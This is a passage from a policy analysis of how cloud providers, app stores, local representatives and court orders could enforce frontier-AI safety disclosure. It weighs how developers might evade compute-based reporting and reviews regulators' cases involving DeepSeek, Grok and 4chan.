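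For developers from listed countries, BIS might be able to start requiring safety disclosure without a new rule. It decides licences case by case and already attaches conditions about conduct. For example, a January 2026 *Federal Register* rule on chip exports to China requires the buyer to have strict know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could similarly make a data centre's licence depend on whether the Chinese developer it serves has filed a safety framework and test results. This condition would matter only if BIS was willing to grant such licences, and a safety framework may not reassure a government that regards the developer as a military threat.

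For everyone else, the government would need a new control that applies regardless of nationality. Sellers could still question data centres, but about filings instead of headquarters. The data centre would have to show that each customer above a certain size was on an official list of filers, such as the FRONTIER Act's, or had shown that it was not training a covered model. Refusing to answer would still be a red flag.

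BIS's threshold would be far too low for this purpose. A threshold of 60 million aggregate TPP, five times the present figure, would equal about 3,800 H100s, which would rent for some $66 million a year on the same assumption as before. A customer using 8-bit numbers could complete a 10^26 run on them in a little over a year. Few companies rent that much from one provider, so the checks would cost little.

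A gentler disclosure rule could follow the recommender exemption, under which a data centre avoids the licence because somebody has filed a report. The rule could require a licence for very large customers in general and waive it for any customer on the list. Filing would then save the developer and its provider time, and neither the seller nor BIS would have to judge the quality of a safety test.

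Legal authority is the harder problem. The Export Control Reform Act permits controls for national security and foreign policy. BIS justified the 2026 rule on the grounds that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Undisclosed models from friendly countries can pose the same dangers, but a developer's failure to file a disclosure form with California isn't itself a threat to national security. BIS would also be extending a power over rented computing that lawyers already dispute. Congress could settle both points by passing a law like the Remote Access Security Act that also includes a clause on disclosure and covers American data centres.

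Allied governments would probably object more to a condition like this than to controls aimed at China. A Norwegian data centre would have to turn away a Swiss developer for failing to file with an American office, even if both had obeyed European law. The United States could reduce these objections by accepting filings under the EU AI Act as equivalent. The European AI Office would then have to confirm who had filed.

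## How AI developers could avoid a computing gatekeeper

Computing does poorly on Kraakman's condition of reliable prevention, because a refused customer can often get chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs 29,000 H100s, or about one in every 700. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced American laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

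If a provider would report a developer or refuse to serve it, the developer could buy its own machines, rent them in another country, use chips that the United States doesn't control, split the work among several providers, train a smaller model or start from a model that somebody else has trained. Few developers could use all of these routes, and most of the routes cost money and also either slow the work or lead to a less capable model.

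### Owning the data centre

The table combines the laboratories' estimated computing power from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the main owners listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Laboratory | Computing power in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
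| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent, SpaceX, in part with outside investors |

These are median estimates with wide margins of error. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. If the medians are right, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48% of the total, and they own almost none of the chips they use. A duty on companies that rent out chips would therefore cover about half of the computing at these five laboratories. Most of the other half is used within the corporate group that owns it, so there is no customer to report.

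It has also become hard to distinguish owning computing equipment from renting it. Anthropic has signed five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom for equipment based on Google's chips, at a total rent of about $161 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the investment firms Macquarie and GIC will own Anthropic's new American data centres and charge it rent. A laboratory that leases its chips from one company and its building from another may have no compute provider in the usual sense.

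At other sites, several companies could be the gatekeeper. At one in Texas, Nvidia holds the lease, Hut 8 is building and running the data centre, and Lambda sells Anthropic the computing (Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*). Lambda has the contract with Anthropic, but Hut 8 probably has the electricity meter. A law would have to name one company as the gatekeeper, most sensibly the one that controls the customer's access to the machines, and require the others to give it their data.

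Buying chips is expensive for a single training run. If each H100 costs $40,000 including its share of the server, network and building (a plausible assumption), 29,000 of them cost nearly $1.2 billion, compared with $140 million to rent them for 100 days. A leading laboratory trains continuously and can spread the cost over several years, as can a state-backed one. A small company would do better to file the disclosure paperwork than to buy chips to avoid it.

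Even the leading laboratories can't switch quickly. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and can leave only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't remedy it. If the law made Amazon report Anthropic's training runs, Anthropic would have to accept this. The contract also makes any threat by Amazon to refuse service much less credible, because Amazon would be turning away $110 billion.

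Governments could respond by putting the duty directly on the owner of any large cluster, whoever uses it. Heim and colleagues wanted companies' internal computing to count, and Romney's bill would have created a register of large data centres. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. This works for owners in a country that enforces the duty. If a developer and its cluster are both outside such countries, the only gatekeeper left is the company that sold it the chips, and the developer may not need that company again for several years.

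### Renting in a country without the duty

Renting computing power abroad is much cheaper than owning it, and a training run can take place almost anywhere. Cloud experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers outside the United States could usually send their training jobs to American data centres without much loss of performance. A developer avoiding an American law could similarly send its job to a data centre outside the United States.

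The number of countries that would have to cooperate to stop developers from avoiding a gatekeeper depends on where cloud companies keep their AI chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues looked for these chips by counting "cloud regions", the groups of linked data centres from which customers choose. In October 2023, six large American and Chinese providers had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these regions, 101 offered AI chips, including 49 in the United States and China. Only 17 countries had chips well suited to training, which the researchers defined as Nvidia's A100 or H100. Another 13 had only older chips, good enough for running finished models.

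*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the census with nine providers, three of them European. It found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries (ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*). Twenty-four of those countries could host training. The United States had 26 of the regions with AI chips, China 22, the EU 27 and other countries 57.

If the United States and the EU each imposed a reporting duty within their own borders, it would cover 53 of the 132 regions, or 40%. American providers ran 87 of the regions, Chinese providers 39 and European providers six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. An American law that bound American companies wherever they operate would therefore cover about two-thirds of the regions without help from any other government.

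The census doesn't show how much computing power this represents, because it records which kinds of chip a region offers but not how many (OECD's *The geography of AI compute*). It also leaves out smaller providers, which have become important to AI developers. Lambda and Nscale are in neither census, and each has a contract with Anthropic worth more than $40 billion.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share of investment was 56%. These shares support a duty based on the operator's nationality, but they are rough because data collection ended in 2024 and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the total value.

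International law generally allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad. The United States already does this under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators demand records from an American company even if it stores them in another country. A disclosure law would need to cover foreign subsidiaries, which BIS left out of its 2024 proposal. The law might conflict with the host country's privacy law, and some foreign customers would move to local providers.

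Agreements among host states would avoid part of this conflict. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a country with training chips could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before letting a training run begin. A filing check would be less demanding. But a government that has just attracted a $10 billion data centre has little reason to burden the centre's customers for California's benefit, and a country that stays out can take business from those that join. The United States could put pressure on that country through its supply of chips, as the 2026 remote-access rule does for a different purpose.

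Renting computing power abroad probably suits the absent developer best, because it needs no new technology and many of the providers are respectable companies. Once the developer has a model to sell, however, it may need computers near its users, since voice assistants and other fast services work better that way. Countries close to its customers would then have some power over it. This matters less for a text chatbot, which can tolerate an extra fifth of a second of delay.

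### Chips from outside US control

A developer could also avoid American chip suppliers altogether by buying Chinese chips, the only substantial alternative. Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. This happened partly because official Nvidia sales to China had paused.

Huawei's 910C chip, its main product for AI training in 2025, is rated at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed. Its successor for 2026, the 950PR, is rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the H100's 8-bit speed. Nvidia has meanwhile moved on to much faster chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That would equal some 470,000 H100s, little more than a quarter of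 what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

This is too little to supply the world but enough for a few very large models. In 2025 Huawei reported training a model on about 6,000 of its chips at 30% of their rated speed. At that rate, a 10^26 run in 100 days would take around 50,000 910Cs, or a twelfth of the planned annual output. Huawei had already trained another model, Pangu Ultra, on 8,192 of its older chips. With 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion tokens, it needed

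6 × 1.35 × 10^11 × 1.32 × 10^13 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

which puts it just above the EU's threshold, without a single American chip.

Chinese developers also have other hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. That excludes smuggled chips and computing power the companies rent abroad. In theory, a million H100 equivalents would be enough for more than 30 clusters of 29,000 H100s.

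Switching suppliers takes time as well as money, because the developer has to rewrite software built around Nvidia's tools. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's. Large state-backed companies can withstand such setbacks, and the Chinese government wants them to try. A developer in Switzerland would have trouble getting Huawei's chips in quantity and would take a legal risk by using them. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's 910 series chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them.

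That warning might deter a data centre operator in Norway that also buys from Nvidia, but not a laboratory in Shanghai. The main way to counter the laboratory is to limit how many chips Huawei can make, and the United States already restricts China's purchases of chipmaking machines and advanced memory. These controls limit how much computing power China has, but a regulator in Sacramento learns nothing from them about how a Chinese laboratory uses it.

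### Splitting a training run

A developer that has to rent computing from providers with a reporting duty could try to keep its use of each one too small to be noticed. The simplest way is to move the training run from one provider to the next. A model with a trillion parameters, plus the other numbers the training program needs to resume, takes up roughly 15 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in under four hours. Ten providers in succession could each carry out a tenth of a run of 10^26 operations, and the moves would add less than two days if each new cluster was ready on time.

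Each provider would still see a customer renting 29,000 chips at once, though only for ten days. To look like a small customer, the developer would have to use many sites at the same time, which is technically harder.

In ordinary training, the chips work on different pieces of text and average their corrections to the model after every step. Each step takes perhaps ten seconds. If the model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, every site would have to send about 2 terabytes per step. Sending that over the same 10-gigabit connection would take 27 minutes, so the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

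In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model separately for several hundred steps, then sends only the total change in its copy since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again from it. With 500 steps between exchanges, each site in the example would train for 83 minutes and then send data for 27. If it also rounded each number to 4 bits, the exchange would take about seven minutes, and the chips would be busy more than 90% of the time. Newer versions send the data while training continues.

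With this method, the model can learn a little less from each operation, even when the network is fast enough, because its copies drift apart between exchanges. The shortfall tends to grow with the number of sites.

Two public projects have trained models over ordinary internet connections. In November 2024, Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. The chips spent 83% of the time computing when the sites were spread around the world, and 96% when all of them were in the United States. Training took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Its developers reported a utilisation of about 94%.

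Training Covenant-72B took eight times as much computation as training INTELLECT-1, but it would have needed 21 times more to reach the EU's threshold and about 200 times more to reach California's. Part of the obstacle is that volunteers don't own enough chips. A company with money could instead connect a few big sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, though it used its own very fast network and had no need to hide.

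Splitting a training run across data centres suits a state-backed developer with several medium-sized sites better than a small group. To stay under BIS's threshold of 758 H100s at every site, an evader would need 39 data centres to finish a 10^26-operation training run in 100 days. It would have to sign 39 contracts, probably through several front companies, and keep all the sites running together throughout.

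Regulators can respond by combining reports from different providers. Each provider would report even customers well below the legal threshold to the same office, which would group the reports by ultimate owner. BIS already counts linked data centres as one. Network traffic might also reveal the training run, since every site would exchange hundreds of gigabytes with the others at regular intervals. Combining reports wouldn't help if the sites were in countries that share no information, or if a provider accepted a false name.

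### Training a smaller model

A developer could also train a model below the threshold and have nothing to hide from its provider. This gets easier each year as researchers find better designs, data and training methods. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a fall of nearly threefold a year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

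10^26 ÷ r^t

operations after t years. At r = 3, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years.

Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the annual factor had risen to about four. The table shows how much the answer depends on the annual factor.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
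|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving every five months) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

Developers of smaller models may also have benefited much less than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from changes that help most at very large scale.

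DeepSeek has shown that a small training run can produce a strong model. Its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final run at under $6 million. On many tests, V3 did about as well as leading American models from earlier that year. The run used about a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, so a provider required to report runs of 10^26 operations or more would not have had to report it.

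This route suits any competent company that is content to follow a year or two behind the leaders, but not one that wants the best current model, because the leaders use the same improvements and far more compute. A fixed threshold therefore gives a regulator a limited period in which only developers with a visible cluster have access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Legislators can lower the threshold as the compute needed falls, but the checks then become more expensive. Under the earlier assumptions, a 10^25 run costs $14 million in rent and a 10^24 run costs $1.4 million, which an ordinary business customer might spend. A threshold of 10^24 would make providers question hundreds or thousands of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. In the EU, the European Commission can instead designate a model as posing systemic risk for its capabilities or reach, even if its training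 compute was below 10^25. That depends on somebody other than the cloud provider testing the model.

### Building on an open-weight model

A small group can save even more by starting with a model that somebody else has trained. If it downloads DeepSeek-V3 and trains it further on a billion tokens of specialised text, it needs about 2.2 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/400,000 of California's threshold. Eight servers with a total of 64 H100s could do this in under three hours at 40% of their rated speed, for about $300 in rent. Real projects need many attempts and usually run less efficiently, but even a job costing 100 times as much would look like ordinary business to the provider.

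The group would probably have no disclosure duty to evade. Under SB 53, later modifications count toward a model's training compute, but whether someone is a frontier developer depends on how much compute they have used themselves. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

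The group can start only from models that others have published, and the best open-weight models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones. This route is therefore of little use to a leading laboratory. The lag may not matter to a group that wants to remove a model's safety training or adapt the model to a harmful purpose.

Alexander objects that open-weight models have made control through cloud companies partly obsolete, and this is hard to answer here. The natural response is to require the original developer to test the model and disclose the results before publishing it, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. That fails if the developer ignores the regulator. The regulator could then turn to the large cloud companies, which also offer open-weight models to their business customers, as Epoch AI notes. A law could forbid them to host a model whose developer has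 filed no disclosure. The developer would lose some American customers, but anyone with a few suitable servers could still run the downloaded file.

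## App stores, local representatives and court orders against foreign services

A developer that avoids every reporting cloud provider usually still needs Apple's and Google's app stores if it offers an app. In 2025, three regulators dealt with one such developer, DeepSeek, which had no office in the European Union and told the first European authority that wrote to it that EU law did not apply. The dispute concerned privacy rather than the risks of DeepSeek's models, but a regulator waiting for a safety report from abroad would face the same problem.

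### DeepSeek leaves the Italian app stores

DeepSeek's chatbot app reached the top of Apple's American app store in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, where the data came from, why and on what legal basis it used the data, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not cover its activities.

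When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app had gone from both stores, but the website still worked for anyone who had already registered. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was still serving Italians and banned it, with immediate effect, from processing their data. Among other breaches, the order lists DeepSeek's failure to answer the main questions, a privacy policy available only in English, and the lack of the EU representative that the GDPR requires of many foreign companies.

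Apple and Google were not gatekeepers in this case. DeepSeek withdrew its app before the Garante issued its order, and the order bound only DeepSeek. Leaving the stores was easier for the company than answering the questions would have been. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later.

Italy's competition authority had more success with a narrower complaint. In June 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information. It closed the case in January 2026, without needing an app store's help, after the company promised better warnings.

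### Ten weeks without downloads in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also began by sending questions to DeepSeek's headquarters, and it tested the service itself. DeepSeek named a local agent on 10 February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). The commission then recommended that the company suspend the app while it fixed its failings, and DeepSeek agreed. The app disappeared from the Korean versions of both stores on the evening of 15 February (PBS NewsHour's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025)). The suspension covered only new downloads, and the website stayed open.

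The commission published its findings in April. DeepSeek had sent users' device and network information, along with the text of their prompts, to the Chinese company Beijing Volcano Engine Technology without proper consent. The Express Tribune reports that DeepSeek told the commission it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. DeepSeek had also claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but did not check users' ages at registration. It added age checks during the inspection, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already passed on, appoint a domestic representative and improve its security.

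On 28 April the app returned to both stores. DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse transfers of their data to companies in China and the United States (Geo News' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*). It had accepted only some of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission concluded the case in November.

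Within three months, DeepSeek gave Korea most of what it had refused Italy. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interest in the country. The commission's chair had said in March that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important. It probably also helped that a ban on new downloads is mild and easy to reverse, so DeepSeek could get its app back by complying.

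The stores' contribution is harder to judge. DeepSeek agreed to the suspension, so nobody tested whether Apple and Google would have removed the app against the company's wishes.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or remove its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not have collected the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). The case closely fits Kraakman's first condition, that direct penalties do not deter.

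On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. It did so under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report illegal material to the company that hosts it. The company must then review the report and decide what to do.

Both companies refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The commissioner planned to complain through the stores' internal procedures under Article 20. If that failed, she could go to an out-of-court settlement body under Article 21, but its decisions do not bind platforms.

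Théodore Christakis, a law professor who co-wrote the study of DeepSeek's first year, thinks the stores had good legal reasons to hesitate. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his two objections. First, the commissioner accused DeepSeek of illegally transferring data to China, but under the European regulators' own guidelines there is no "transfer" when a foreign company collects data directly from a user. Second, a notice under Article 16 only tells the platform about an alleged breach and does not oblige anyone to remove anything.

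Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can become liable for illegal material once it knows about it. But a notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A dispute over the meaning of "transfer" requires such an examination, so Apple and Google could refuse at little risk. In Kraakman's terms, they could easily have stopped the downloads, but they could not verify the breach without difficulty and had no incentive to try.

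A missing safety filing would suit this procedure better. If the European Commission's AI Office stated in a notice that a developer had never notified it of a model above the legal threshold, the store would have little to examine. The law's definition of illegal content covers services that break EU law, so an app built on that model might qualify. The store could still argue that the breach concerned the model and not the app.

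Christakis would prefer a binding order under Article 9 of the same act, which the store could challenge in court. He would reserve it for companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate. This design is better because a public authority would decide whether the developer had broken the law. But Article 9 only regulates the form and handling of such orders, and the power to issue them must come from another law. The GDPR's corrective powers are aimed at the companies that process the data, so a privacy regulator might have to rely on national law for power over app stores.

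Even a successful order would have left the website available and had little effect on DeepSeek's worldwide business. Christakis and Raj report that downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after the company released its R1 model. They cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. They credit regulators with keeping its share low in the West, but the regulators' effect is difficult to separate from the strength of ChatGPT and its American rivals, especially in Germany, where the stores never removed the app.

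### China's checks before listing

Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis" (technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video) have required app stores to verify that an app has the necessary security assessment and registration. Stores must also refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules, whereas the Berlin commissioner could only request such action.

The Chinese government published further rules for generative AI in July 2023, to take effect on 15 August. About two weeks before that date, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store, more than 100 according to press reports. Apple told the maker of OpenCat, one of the removed apps, that the app was associated with ChatGPT, which did not have the permits to operate in China.

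Many of these apps came from small companies that passed users' questions to OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the removal of other companies' apps gave it no reason to register there. The removals cut off access to a foreign model without producing any information about it.

A company that wants to stay in the Chinese market has to make disclosures when it registers, but only to the government. Under a February 2024 technical standard, developers should test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Much of the list of risks concerns forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of commercial or personal rights, and very little resembles the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53. The Cyberspace Administration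 of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

The regulator publishes the names of registered services, and since April 2024 apps have had to display the name and registration number of the model they use. An app store can therefore check the number against a list, as a cloud provider could under the FRONTIER Act, without having to understand the safety tests.

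China added another check on 1 September 2025, when its measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect. Before listing an app, a store must ask the developer whether the app generates content with AI. If it does, the store must verify the developer's material on how it labels that content, visibly and in the file's metadata. The store can check whether the developer has described a labelling method, but it would have to test the app to learn whether the method works.

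These checks by stores and platforms miss a lot. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, which began in April 2025, the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 products, including apps and the smaller programs that run inside apps such as WeChat. Some had offered AI services without registering.

China's system meets Kraakman's condition of reliable prevention better than anything in Europe, mainly because it doesn't depend on the app stores alone. Under the 2023 rules, the regulator can have network operators block a foreign generative AI service that violates Chinese law. Users who can't find the app then can't use the website either, unless they use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. A democracy could copy the store check without the national internet filter, but many users would then switch to the web.

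### The calls to remove Grok and X

Apple and Google can also remove an app for breaking their own rules, without a request from a regulator. In January 2026, American politicians and campaigners asked them to use this power against a large American company.

Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, had found that its chatbot Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in very little clothing. On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until the company dealt with the problem. They pointed out that the stores' terms prohibit such material. A group of 28 advocacy organisations made a similar demand a few days later.

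Neither store removed either app, but X did change the product. It first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries were investigating. The calls for the app stores to act may have added to the pressure, but X might well have made the same changes without them.

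The stores had reasons to be careful about removing X's app. X has hundreds of millions of users, so removal would have affected a great deal of ordinary speech. Musk's companies had also sued Apple in August 2025, claiming that it favoured ChatGPT in its store, and a removal could have become evidence in that case. The situation clearly meets Kraakman's second condition, that private incentives are too weak. The stores hardly faced the detection problem that had excused them in Berlin, since anyone could look at the pictures.

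The stores behaved differently when the federal TikTok law exposed them to fines of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to reach the app. Apple and Google removed TikTok, one of the most popular apps in the country, from their American stores as the law took effect in January 2025. They restored it in mid-February, after the Justice Department assured them that it would not penalise them.

For safety disclosure, a legislature would therefore have to impose a duty on the stores rather than rely on their terms of service. A fine for each user would be excessive for a missing form, and the TikTok case suggests that the stores would act on a much smaller threat if it was credible. Like cloud providers, they would need an official list of the developers in breach, so that they did not have to judge compliance themselves.

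### A representative who must resign

The EU AI Act tries to put somebody within reach before a dispute begins. Under Article 54, a company from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose AI model on the market there. The appointment is a written mandate, and it has to allow the representative to:

1. verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties for such models;
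2. keep a copy of the documentation for the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market;
3. give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, when the office makes a reasoned request;
4. cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

The authorities may write to the representative instead of the provider. This solves the problem of serving papers on a company with no local address. The FRONTIER Act does not solve that problem.

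If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its duties under the act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. This makes the representative a whistleblower in Zittrain's sense. It also has some of the bouncer's power, because a provider that keeps offering its model without a representative is breaking the law.

The weakness is that the provider chooses and pays the representative. A representative that resigns loses a client, and the provider can look for another that asks fewer questions, which is how wrongdoers get around honest gatekeepers. The AI Office would at least have the first representative's reasons for resigning, so it would know what to ask the second.

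The representative also risks little under the act. The fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider, and the separate fines for representatives cover those acting for makers of high-risk AI systems, but not those appointed under Article 54. The Digital Services Act is stricter, since a foreign platform's legal representative can be held liable for the platform's breaches. Similar liability here would make representatives check clients' documents much more carefully before taking them on, and might make it difficult for an unknown foreign company to find a representative at all.

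Providers are also exempt from appointing a representative for a model released under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and design published, unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 was well below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so it would probably have been exempt.

DeepSeek's record under the GDPR also shows how slowly a reluctant company can meet such a duty. It named its EU representative only in late May 2025, nearly four months after the Italian order cited the omission. Christakis and Raj still consider the requirement a useful tool for regulators. The omission is easy to prove, whereas establishing where a company's data went might take months. A missing representative under the AI Act would be similarly easy to prove.

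A developer that never appoints a local representative faces mainly direct penalties. The European Commission can fine it and ask it to restrict or withdraw the model, but Article 54 does not require cloud companies, app stores or other suppliers to check for a representative before doing business with the developer.

### Importers and distributors

The AI Act does give suppliers that duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The method comes from EU product safety law, under which the companies that bring a foreign machine or toy into the market share responsibility for its paperwork. An importer is an EU company that first places a foreign company's system on the EU market. A distributor is any later company in the supply chain that makes the system available.

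| | Importer | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
| What it must check | The provider has assessed the system's conformity with the law, drawn up the technical documentation and appointed a representative; the system carries the CE mark and comes with its declaration and instructions | The system carries the CE mark and comes with its declaration and instructions; the provider and importer have met certain duties, such as giving their names and addresses |
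| If it has reason to think that the system breaks the rules | It may not place the system on the market | It may not make the system available |
| If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or basic rights | It must tell the provider, the representative and the authorities | It must tell the provider or importer |
| Maximum fine for a large company | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

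These duties have not yet begun to apply, so there is no enforcement record. On paper they satisfy Kraakman's conditions fairly well. A business mostly has to check that documents exist, which it can do at reasonable cost, and the fines give it a reason to do so. It is less clear that the duties would prevent violations, because a foreign company that sells directly to European customers over the internet may have no importer, just as it may have no European cloud provider.

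The duties also apply only to high-risk systems. A general chatbot is usually not one, so a European company that resells access to a foreign frontier model does not have to check whether the developer has a representative or has notified the AI Office. With a short amendment, legislators could extend the importer's checklist to models that pose systemic risk. This would affect few companies, most of them large cloud companies that already have compliance departments.

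### British court orders against a website's suppliers

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires search engines, and websites and apps where users share content, to assess and reduce the risks of illegal material and to protect children. It applies to foreign services with a significant number of British users. If a service ignores the regulator, Ofcom, a court can order other companies to stop supporting it.

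The act allows courts to make two kinds of order. A service restriction order requires companies to withdraw services that help the offending site operate, such as payment processing, advertising or links in search results. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to impede access to the site. A court may make an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has not been, or would not be, enough to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

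Ofcom normally has to show that the provider is breaking a duty and that it has ignored Ofcom's decision, has failed to pay a fine or is likely to disobey. Ofcom can skip some of these steps if the risk of harm is serious enough. The court must then be satisfied that an order is appropriate for preventing harm and proportionate to the risk. In urgent cases, the court can make an interim order.

This arrangement solves the problem Berlin could not overcome. Ofcom would argue that a foreign company had broken British law and a judge would decide, so Apple would not have to work that out itself. Each supplier would receive an instruction about one named service. The detection condition hardly matters here, because the public authority does the detecting.

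Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board known for extreme content and anonymous users, for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. An AI regulator might ask for similar information from a developer with no presence in its country. 4chan did not answer, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000.

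4chan refused to pay. It and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that the British demands violated their right to free speech. In March 2026 Ofcom imposed much larger fines, mainly because 4chan had no effective age checks. By the end of that month, after more than nine months of investigating the site, Ofcom had still not asked a court for an order against 4chan's suppliers.

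Ofcom may have had tactical reasons to wait. An order would have invited a difficult case about free speech and proportionality, and the American lawsuit was still open. But when an uncooperative provider has no assets in Britain, fines depend on the threat of an order for their force, and that threat weakens each time Ofcom issues another fine instead.

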